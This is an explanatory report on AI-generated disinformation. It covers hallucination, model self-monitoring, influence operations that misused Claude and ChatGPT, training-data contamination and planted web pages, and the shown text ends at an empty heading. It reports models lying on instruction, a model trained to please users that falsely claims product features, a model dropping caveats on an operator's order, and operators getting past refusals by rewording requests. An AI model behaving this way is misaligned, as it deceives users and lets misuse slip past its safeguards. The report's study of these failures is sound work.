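# AI-generated disinformation: its effects on public belief, and whether models that monitor themselves can help detect it

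## Disinformation, honest error and what it means for a model to monitor itself

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive others. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it easier to produce. Anyone who can type a request can have a model write a fake news report, or the same rumour in fifty different wordings. Models also give false answers to ordinary questions, without anyone intending to deceive. Researchers have tried to measure how such content affects people's beliefs. More recently, some have asked whether a model could limit the damage by tracking which questions it can answer correctly and what it is doing, an ability that psychologists call metacognition when they study it in people.

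A political operative who posts that a polling place has moved, knowing that it has not, is spreading disinformation. A neighbour who believes the post and repeats it is spreading the same false claim, but is not lying. Misinformation is the wider term for false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it. Some writers use it more narrowly. *Information Disorder* (Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, Council of Europe, 2017) limits "mis-information" to falsehoods that people share without meaning harm, and adds "mal-information" for genuine material, often private, that people share in order to hurt. The wider sense suits language models better, since a reader who sees a false polling address in a chatbot's answer usually cannot tell whether anyone intended it.

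The operative could also mislead voters without writing a false sentence. A post might accurately report that the library turned voters away at the last primary because of a flood, but leave out that it has since reopened. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that praises a fund's strong historical returns and omits the high risks. A fact-checker who checked each sentence in either message would find no errors.

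A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces as if it were fact, without anyone having asked it to deceive. In 2024, election officials and AI researchers tested five language models at Columbia University and found them prone to sending voters to polling places that do not exist, according to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*. Accuracy has improved since, though audits differ on how much. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's AI search summaries in autumn 2025, and none in either a few months later, in a round that covered fewer states. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) still judged 12% of answers to its general questions in English capable of seriously misleading a voter. Two answers from the model Muse Spark gave the date of Election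 Day as November 4, a day late.

Definitions of hallucination also vary, so an answer can count as a hallucination under one definition but not another. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, include fluent text that is inaccurate or lacks outside support, so even a correct address could qualify if the model guessed it. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, count only confident errors. If a model names the wrong school but adds that it is unsure, they call the answer a hypothesis. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticizes most tests in the field for missing this difference, because they score only whether the answer is right and treat an error expressed with appropriate doubt the same as one expressed with none.

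### From a model's output to a changed belief

Several things have to happen in turn before a false address can keep someone from voting. Wardle and Derakhshan describe three phases that bring a false claim to its audience: creation, production and distribution. The remaining steps happen to the person who receives the claim, whom they call the interpreter. No single kind of study covers the whole sequence.

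| Link | In the example | Studies that can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| A model produces the claim | It writes that voters should go to the school | Audits, which put set questions to chatbots; records of real campaigns |
| The claim reaches someone | A voter asks the chatbot, or sees the post | Surveys of chatbot use; platform records; field trials |
| The person believes it | The voter thinks the school is the right place | Experiments and field trials that measure belief |
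| The belief lasts | The voter still thinks so on Election Day | Studies that question the same people again later |
| The person passes it on or acts on it | The voter tells a neighbour, or drives to the school | Platform records, for sharing; few studies follow what people do offline |

Each study design has a limitation. An audit can show that a chatbot gives wrong answers, but not that any real voter asked the question. Records of a campaign include the posts and often the number of views, but seldom what viewers thought of the posts. Experiments measure belief directly, but participants read the false article because researchers gave it to them. In ordinary life, most people might have scrolled past it. A field trial studies people during their normal use of a chatbot, so conditions are more realistic but researchers have somewhat less control.

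Exposure to AI output is now common. States United cites a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of US adults used AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and about four in ten used them to search for information. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-wave experiment on material that warns people about a rumour before they meet it. The second wave helps researchers look for lasting effects, which matters because a shift that disappears within days may never influence a vote.

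The share of people affected shrinks at each step between a wrong answer and a lasting false belief. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, half of the people who receive a wrong answer believe it, and half of those still believe it on Election Day. Then 2.5% of the people who asked hold the false belief on Election Day. A high rate at one step can therefore go with a small overall effect, or with a large one if enough people asked.

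### Why fluent text carries no mark of truth

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probabilities come from training, in which the model processes an enormous amount of writing. During training, a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable.

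Truth affects this process only indirectly, because people often write true things. That is enough for a model to learn the capital of Australia, on which a great many texts agree. But the polling place for one precinct may appear in only a handful of documents, some of them out of date. The training text still contains countless sentences that give a school, a street and a number, so the model produces a well-formed address whether or not it is the correct one. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucination as a by-product of this kind of training that developers cannot fully prevent on questions the model has not seen.

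The model generates the true address and the false one by the same steps, so it can word them the same way. The probabilities behind the words contain some information about how certain an answer is, but a reader normally sees only the words.

### Metacognition in people and in models

Most people have failed to recall a name they were sure they knew. In 1965 the psychologist Josef Hart showed that such feelings of knowing are a reliable guide to what a person can remember, and in the following decade John Flavell coined the term metacognition for knowledge about one's own thinking, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) distinguish an object level, which does the mental work, from a meta-level, which holds a running model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, and control is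 the flow in the other direction. A student revising for an exam is monitoring when she judges that she has not yet learned a chapter, and exercising control when she goes back to it.

Her judgement may be quite wrong. In an earlier experiment that the psychologists Nelson and Narens describe, people had to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but then recalled only 49%. Nelson and Narens treat introspection as an instrument with distortions, like an imperfect telescope. It still matters because people act on their introspective judgements.

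Some of the evidence in the encyclopedia's entry suggests that people are more confident in answers they would reliably give again, and that confident answers tend to be the ones most other people give, right or wrong. Similarly, Yona and colleagues want "I am confident" from a language model to mean that it would probably repeat the answer if asked again. That is useful to know, but a repeatable answer can still be wrong. A model could plausibly repeat a false claim every time if the claim is common in its training text.

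Researchers began applying the word "metacognition" to language models around 2023 and have used it more loosely. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find no agreed definition. Many papers use the word for any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its own answer. Others use it for a model's ability to evaluate its competence from its internal representations, or for its internal belief that it knows something, correct or not. A stricter definition requires evidence that a model changes its strategy when the task changes. Researchers also dispute whether models monitor themselves at all or only imitate the way self-aware people write, and Liu and colleagues conclude that models do not yet have robust metacognition. A functional definition is enough for limiting false content. In this sense, a model monitors itself if some internal signal varies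 with how reliable its answer is, or with whether it is misleading someone, and its behaviour depends on that signal.

A model with this capacity could respond to the question about the polling place in several ways. It could name the library, state its doubt and tell the voter to confirm with the county. If it had access to a search engine, it could look up the address. It could decline to name a place and send the voter to the official lookup page. If it had already given a false address, it could report afterwards that the address was false.

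The behaviour alone does not prove that the model is monitoring itself. States United found that ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 88.2% of its answers about polling places, compared with 33.6% of its answers to other election questions. The model could have been responding to a gap in its knowledge, since it could not tell where the user lived. It could equally have learned in training to respond this way to the words "polling location". Yona and colleagues warn that expressions of doubt are ambiguous in the same way, because a model can learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure, regardless of its internal state.

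### The mistaken model and the instructed model

A model may give a false polling place because it has the wrong address or because someone told it to lie, and the text can be identical in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the model "knows" the right address, meaning that it reliably gives that address when someone asks plainly.

Huan and colleagues define both hallucination and lying using the total probability that a model assigns to correct answers. The rate of hallucination is one minus that probability when the model is asked a plain question, and the rate of lying is one minus that probability when it has an incentive or an instruction to lie. The second measure makes sense only for facts the model knows, since otherwise it would count ignorance as lying.

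In their simplest test, they told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to lie about the capital of Australia. Candidate answers such as Sydney and Melbourne appeared inside the model before it produced the first word of its answer. The team then searched the model's 1,024 "attention heads", which carry information between positions in the text, for those most responsible for lying. When they switched off 12 of these heads, the model gave false answers about as rarely as it did when nobody had asked it to lie. Without the instruction to lie, it almost always answered these questions correctly, so it had the knowledge to answer truthfully. Short factual lies by one small model are an easy case, but they show that a model can give a false answer even when it is able to give a true one.

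A model can also be indifferent to the truth, which falls between error and deliberate lying. Liang and colleagues measure this indifference by comparing the probability a model places on a statement being true, *p*, with whether the model asserts it, *y* (1 for yes, 0 for no). Their index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y* over many statements. A correlation near +1 means that the model asserts the statements it rates as likely to be true, even if those ratings are wrong. Near −1, it systematically asserts the ones it rates as unlikely. Near zero, its claims have little relation to its internal probabilities, and the index approaches 1.

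They also showed that a model can drift in that direction without being told to deceive. In a simulated shop, an assistant running on the small model Llama-3-8b dealt with customers who wanted a product with a particular feature. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, the assistant still claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before further training to please users, and in 67.9% afterwards. When the information was missing, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's internal estimates did not worsen to the same extent. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it.

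These differences determine what self-monitoring would have to do. A mistaken model would have to detect that its answer may be wrong. If it has internal signs of uncertainty, it can report them, search, or decline to answer. If it would give the same wrong address every time, it has no uncertainty to report, and Yona and colleagues accept that only better knowledge will fix such "honest mistakes". How much self-monitoring helps with errors therefore depends a good deal on how often models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, which is an empirical question.

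A model instructed to give a false address already has the right one, so a search adds nothing. Stating doubt does not help much either, because an operative can delete the caveat before posting. The model would have to monitor its own conduct and detect that the text it is writing contradicts what it would say if asked plainly. It could then refuse, or report the falsehood to someone other than the person who ordered it. Yona and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to confess to deliberate violations, but the skill did not carry over to hallucinations. Their explanation is that a model cannot report an error it does not represent internally.

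An operative can avoid this kind of check by withholding the relevant facts from the model. A request for a friendly notice that voting has moved from the library to the school looks like routine office work, and a model with no record of the real location has nothing to compare it with. The notice is disinformation because the operative intends to deceive, but the model, like the honest neighbour, has no information showing that it is false. An outside lookup might detect the falsehood where introspection cannot. Paltering is difficult to detect for a different reason. Every sentence about the flooded library would pass a test of truth, so the model would have to assess the impression the sentences leave together.

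Better self-monitoring does not necessarily make a model more honest. Liu and colleagues point out that a dishonest model could use awareness of its internal processes to hide them from its evaluators.

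## How influence operations and campaigns have used AI

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway an audience while hiding who is behind it. Before language models, a large operation needed a large staff. During the 2016 US election, a team of 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak across 470 pages, accounts and groups, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. More recently, one operator in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to generate at least 300 fake news stories and 1,500 headlines, and wrote in an internal message that "no one knows the news is fake."

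Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes this case and eight others, all of which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators worked for governments, state media, marketing firms, domestic political interests and, in one case, an opposition movement in exile. Company reports like this one are the most detailed source on how operators use AI, because a company can see what operators ask its model to do. It can't follow the material once an operator publishes it elsewhere.

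### From the plan to the published post

Operators have used models at every stage of their work, starting with planning. An Istanbul technology firm used Claude to build a system that profiled voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies from census and electoral data. A user whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on UN investigators who had criticized the country's conduct in Sudan.

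A Kenyan operator gave Claude a topic, talking points and hashtags, and had it write batches of 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous public comment. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator used the same template to advertise retail brands. Anthropic concluded that the operator had already decided on the political message and wanted Claude to produce many tweets that sounded natural.

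Translation was one of the earliest reported uses. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Doppelganger, a Russian network that imitates real news sites, had used OpenAI's tools to translate Russian articles into English and French. Models can also remove the traces that translation leaves. In a case OpenAI disclosed in August 2026, Russian operators told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian.

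Personas have become more elaborate. People working for media outlets of the Iranian opposition group MEK had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They then used the model to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know an AI was involved. The group also made video avatars that looked like ordinary Iranians, with Persian voices.

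LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake news sites with fictitious reporters and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It used Claude to write some articles from scratch and rewrite others from real journalism, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. The agency's political line changed with the customer. It also asked Claude for three or four internal links per article to raise the sites in search rankings. These rankings can affect chatbots' answers as well as what people read, because chatbots can draw on search results.

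Operators rely more on software than on writing when they post content and measure its reach. The Bangladeshi operator wrote a script that queued YouTube videos well in advance. The Malaysian platform made its roughly 1,000 fake X accounts behave like real ones for a while before using them, and its dashboards tracked likes and views. Some operators also need to report to a client or employer. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) notes that China-linked groups have used AI to collect data and to draft internal reports for the party-state. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a team, probably at a private Chinese company with provincial government clients, that wrote short English comments aimed mainly at Americans.

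OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that operators usually combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different points in an operation. No single company is therefore likely to see the whole operation.

### Iranian institutions and Russian state media

In the Iranian case, Anthropic tied each of three accounts to a state propaganda institution. One of these institutions was the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which runs a network of cultural attachés abroad. The user of that account described the attachés' role as "not to be the narrator, but the director." Much of the work was planning documents: doctrine manuals, sets of personas, schedules for amplifying posts and a nine-part portfolio for influence abroad. Anthropic judged that this work would have taken a fully staffed office without AI.

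The Iranian users also had Claude turn official intelligence bulletins into posts that appeared to come from foreign writers or ordinary citizens. The posts were in six languages, with plans for 20. During the 2026 war between Iran, the United States and Israel, the users attributed false claims to Western research institutions, including RAND and Brookings. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so they connected through VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers, but they told Claude their institutions, roles and locations.

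Four people used Claude to edit and prepare material for Russian state media outlets that already had an audience, including Sputnik and RT. One, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, turned local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles for Sputnik's Telegram channel and the news agency RIA Novosti. Other outlets then repeated the stories, which made claims from a single source seem independently confirmed. The same person amplified fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025. Another of the four, an employee of a state outlet, produced captions, tickers and voiceover scripts for live television, and at least one of these went on air.

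In a case connected to Russian state media, an AI model marked some claims as unverified. The operator told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed, so readers never saw them.

Claude also objected in other operations, but its refusals were far from reliable. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, ran the daily output of a radio station founded by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization. Claude refused to name real people as militants, which would have exposed them to the security forces, and the operator attributed the material to anonymous sources instead. The operators of the Malaysian platform got past a refusal over a defamatory dossier by negotiating milder wording. The Bangladeshi program obtained hundreds of invented stories.

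Much of the remaining work, such as translations and employment contracts, contained no false statements that the model could have flagged, because the deception was about who was speaking.

### The fake research institute

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operation that used AI for only a small part of its deception. The International Burke Institute presented itself as an expert community in Israel. Its website listed famous scholars, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia and disparaged Western countries. The ChatGPT accounts used to promote the institute very likely originated in Russia.

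ChatGPT did not write the website's text. OpenAI examined 36 articles published under the names of the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One of the copied articles, on migration policy, came from a real think tank but carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Other texts seem to have been machine-translated from a Slavic language. One called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light.

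The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts that linked to the site and replies to real writers on the publishing platform Substack. One of them wrote German posts criticizing Ukraine and the EU for a Telegram channel. Another made logos for a dozen channels aimed at five countries, and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of what those channels were doing.

The institute misled readers more than any sentence in the posts did. But the posts exposed the operation, because OpenAI was investigating AI-generated comments and traced them to the institute.

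### One propaganda site before and after AI

Company reports show what operators used a model for, but rarely what they could have done without it. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough comparison by examining DC Weekly, a site that looked like an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian operation, before and after it adopted AI. Until September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word, largely from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. From September 20, it used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them. The date is clear because the operators carelessly published some of the model's notes, including a note that an article "adopts a cynical tone when discussing the US government." Other notes scored each source story for importance, which suggests that the operators also used AI to choose what to run.

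The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the site adopted AI, its daily output was 2.4 times as high as in the busier part of the earlier period. The researchers chose this cautious baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch.

The researchers also tested whether the site covered more subjects. They used a statistical model to sort the text into 28 topics and estimate the share *p* of each article that belonged to each topic. They then calculated each article's entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero when an article has a single topic and rises as it spreads over more of them. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45 after the switch. Entropy measures how mixed individual articles were, so a site with one-topic articles on 28 different subjects would still score zero. There is more direct evidence that the site broadened,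 because after the switch DC Weekly drew on Fox News and a range of Russian state media, and wrote more about crime, guns and international affairs. The increase in crime and guns remained when the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

To check whether higher output had made the articles worse, the researchers showed a sample of American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period, and analysed 880 responses. Articles from both periods raised agreement with their main claim. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

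An important weakness of the study, which the researchers acknowledge, is that other things may have changed at the site when it adopted AI. Its sources did change, and a new budget or manager could also have raised output. AI also may not have produced the site's most successful story, which falsely claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated it. Wack and colleagues believe the rewritten articles served mostly to make such false stories look like the work of a real newspaper.

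### How far the content travelled

Anthropic and OpenAI both rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content that stays in one community on one platform) to Category Six. Anthropic assigned the ratings below, except for the fake institute's, which OpenAI assigned.

| Operation | Size | Reach that the company found | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | Batches of 50 tweets | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One |
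| French agency's news sites | About 70 sites, 8,913 articles, over 300 X accounts | Little engagement from real audiences | Two |
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 fake X accounts | No evidence of spread into real communities | Two |
| Bangladeshi fake news | At least 300 stories and 1,500 headlines | Videos on several channels, with no sign of wider spread | Three |
| Iranian state institutions | Posts in six languages, over 100 channels | Channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards | Three |
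| Fake Israeli institute | A website, social media accounts, a dozen Telegram channels | Few views per post; mostly 10,000 to 20,000 followers per Telegram channel | Low Three |
| Central African radio station | Daily broadcasts | FM listeners, Telegram channels and local news outlets | Four |

How much an operation published had little to do with how many people it reached. The French agency published thousands of articles that hardly anyone seems to have read, while the radio station reached the public because people already listened to it. Anthropic likewise found the widest genuine reach where state broadcasters carried the material. Making text easier to produce does not find an audience for it, although some of these operations might have found one if Anthropic had not intervened early.

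The categories are only roughly comparable. OpenAI describes Category Three as including some signs of spread to authentic audiences, but Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi videos that rating without finding any. Operators' own figures are even less reliable. The Malaysian dashboards recorded millions of views and likes for one official, but the platform existed partly to generate artificial views, and one request was for a million of them.

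### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

Election campaigns can reach an audience more easily than influence operations because they can buy advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks US election advertising, counted 164 political ads that used AI by early September, up from 33 in May (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). It looked for AI disclaimers, followed news reports and had its own staff flag suspicious images. By October 11 the count had reached 220 videos, and spending had reached $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 in 2024 (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a later total from the journalism institute Poynter and attributes 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups.

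These sums are mostly the cost of showing the ads, and they include every ad in which researchers detected AI. An ad that uses a computer-generated handshake instead of stock footage therefore counts in full, as does one that fabricates an opponent's words. The totals show how normal AI has become in campaigning, but not how much was spent on deception. They are also too low, because AI often leaves no visible trace and no federal rule requires a disclaimer. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026) put all ad spending for the cycle at over $7 billion by late October. AI ads would be less than 3% of that if the totals cover the same kinds of advertising.

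The Texas Senate race produced clear examples of deceptive fakes. An ad for the Republican Ken Paxton showed an AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a fabricated monologue about God and gender. Another ad is harder to classify. Reuters (2026) reported that the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee had used a realistic AI version of Talarico to read out posts he had written years earlier. Talarico had never recorded himself reading them, and the AI version added approving remarks such as "So true." A small label in the corner identified the video as AI-generated.

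More than 70% of the AI videos in the October count had no disclosure. The lack of disclosure matters a great deal for a false monologue but much less for a handshake or for the cartoonish ads from the Los Angeles mayoral race, which Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) cites as a less deceptive use of AI. There are few figures on how many people saw particular fakes. PolitiFact found that AI ads about Talarico from the group Citizens for Sanity had appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times by late June. That count can include the same person several times, and it doesn't show whether anyone believed the ads.

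### Swarms of AI personas

Researchers warned in the journal *Science* in 2026 that future influence operations could use "swarms" of AI personas, which would be more capable than any of these cases. The personas would coordinate with one another, remember earlier exchanges and adapt to people's reactions with little human direction. A swarm could make a fringe opinion look like a consensus, and its members would not post the identical text that can expose fake accounts.

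Several of the components already exist. The MEK-aligned group ran a shared AI agent whose memory files held approved sources, banned words and advice on avoiding detection, so it could keep producing content without someone directing each session. It also held real conversations under a stolen identity. The Malaysian platform managed about a thousand accounts, and the Bangladeshi pipeline needed little supervision once running.

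People still made the important decisions. A committee approved the MEK-aligned group's content, and in Kenya the operator chose every message. The Malaysian accounts seem to have served largely to inflate engagement figures. In its nine cases, Anthropic describes no personas that worked out a shared strategy and revised it as their audience responded. The forecast is technically plausible, especially as agents improve, but the evidence so far is stronger that AI helps produce content than that the content influences people. National conditions also matter. *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism* (Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley, 2026) found that political elites' use of AI varied across six countries, and criticized research that treats AI's transformative effect as inevitable.

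### Undetected operations and unmeasured beliefs

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show how common such operations are. A company also sees only how its own models are used, so it can't detect an operator who runs an open-weight model on private hardware. Careless operators are probably over-represented. The Iranian users named their employers, and DC Weekly published its instructions to the model. More careful operations may have reached larger audiences or failed unnoticed.

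Outside tips help AI companies find some of the operations they miss. Anthropic found the Central African operation through a tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, and the Kenyan posts through a tip from OpenAI. But Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that three US agencies, including the FBI, had cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign influence operations. A fall in known cases could therefore reflect weaker detection.

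Effects on belief are even harder to determine from these records. Anthropic states that the Kenyan posts failed to influence any real people, but engagement figures can't establish this, because a reader can change their mind without clicking anything. High figures are also hard to interpret. The Internet Research Agency's posts reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, and researchers still disagree about what difference the posts made.

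## How ordinary chatbots come to repeat false claims

A chatbot can repeat a false claim about the news even when the user isn't trying to get one. The model may have learned the claim in training, guessed, accepted a mistake in the question, or taken the claim from a web page. More than one of these can contribute to the same answer, and the reader usually can't tell which did.

### False text in the training data

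The web text in a model's training data includes rumours, outdated reports and propaganda. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models reproduce some of these errors. Later rounds of training, which turn the raw model into a usable chatbot, reduce some errors, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

Governments add a good deal of text to chatbots' training data, even when they aren't trying to influence AI. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinese-language part of an open training dataset with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came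 from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

The team then trained a small open model, Llama 2 13B, further on the scripted news. After only 6,400 examples, its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. A favourable answer isn't necessarily false. The model had also been trained on little Chinese text before, which probably made its answers easier to shift.

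Labelling false text as false may not stop a model from learning it as true. Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* (2026) describes research in which models absorbed false statements from their training data despite repeated written warnings that they were false. If the same happens with news, a model could learn a rumour from the fact-check that corrects it.

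*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* found evidence to the contrary when it tested four models on 63 fabrications from eight real influence operations. The models rejected 93% of the fabrications that a certified fact-checker had debunked, compared with 76% of the others. Their answers also shared vocabulary with corrections that were available when the models were trained. But fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, which other reliable sources probably cover too, so the corrections may not explain the whole difference. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had written about them.

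### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Removing every false document from the training text would not stop models from making things up. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that some errors follow from the training method, because many facts fit no pattern. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, or one precinct's polling place from those of other precincts. After initial training, the share of such facts that a model gets wrong should be at least roughly as large as the share that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

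The model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered a fixed list of questions, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. They blame the tests that developers use to compare models for encouraging guessing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." On such tests, a model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so even guessing a birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

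Their remedy is to deduct points for errors and to state the rule in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so the expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*). This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. Suppose a model is deciding whether to name the school as a voter's polling place:

| Chance that the school is right | Expected score with no penalty | Error costs 1 point (*t* = 0.5) | Error costs 9 points (*t* = 0.9) |
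|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −5.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty, the model should name the school however doubtful it is. Under the strictest rule it should do so only at 95%.

This argument about incentives doesn't measure how many hallucinations the tests cause. Other parts of training may have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. The remedy also works only if the model can estimate *p* reasonably well. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The disagreement between the dates was a clear sign of guessing that no single answer provided.

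### Questions with a false premise

In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv, and Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine. Someone who had seen those posts might ask a chatbot why Ukraine bombed the monastery. If the chatbot offered a reason, it would confirm the false claim, even if it would have correctly named Russia when asked who was responsible.

Training can encourage this kind of agreement. Developers commonly train models to give answers that human raters like, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that raters prefer answers that agree with them. A model can therefore learn to agree with users even when they are wrong.

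NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used the monastery question in a test with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China or Iran. One question was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed that the event was real ("why did this happen?"). NewsGuard put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. NPR counted an answer as a debunk if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

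*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots tested debunked false claims about three-quarters of the time, and that all of them corrected a false premise about a monastery. In 12 of 180 answers, they did not challenge the claim at all. The remaining answers were muddled.

NPR reported the results for neutral and leading questions together, so the test doesn't show how much a false premise raised the error rate. Half of the 180 answers were to leading questions, and only 12 of the 180 failed completely, so the rate of complete failure on leading questions was at most about 13%. The difference between leading and neutral questions could be larger among the muddled answers.

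### Planted and unreliable pages in web searches

A chatbot that searches the web can report events after its training, but it can also repeat whatever it finds. The risk is greatest in a "data void", a topic on which little reliable material exists. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, give the example of a parent who asks whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for children. If a seller invented the name, the only pages about it may be the seller's own.

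The researchers built 56 data voids, published one page for each and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of answers. The figure was 42.3% for pages on websites that search engines could find more easily. Only 26.8% of the content that the chatbots used or cited came with a warning. These rates apply only to people who already know the planted term and ask about it.

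Guerra and colleagues also varied the tone of the questions. Sceptical wording made the planted page slightly less likely to succeed, and the study was large enough to rule out an effect as big as halving the odds. Using more of the attacker's keywords in a question made success more likely. What a user has already heard about a topic may therefore matter more than how sceptical the user sounds.

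A chatbot can also find an unreliable page on a topic that has reliable ones. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models one reliable and one unreliable source and told them to ignore the unreliable one. In one pairing, the unreliable source still influenced 43% of summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models are older, but the task was also easier than a live search because the instructions warned them.

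Search may have raised error rates partly by making chatbots answer more questions. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, refusals fell from 31% to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025). Among responses that weren't refusals, the share repeating false claims rose from 26% to 35%. The share of all responses that neither refused nor repeated the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%.

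### What the news audits count as a failure

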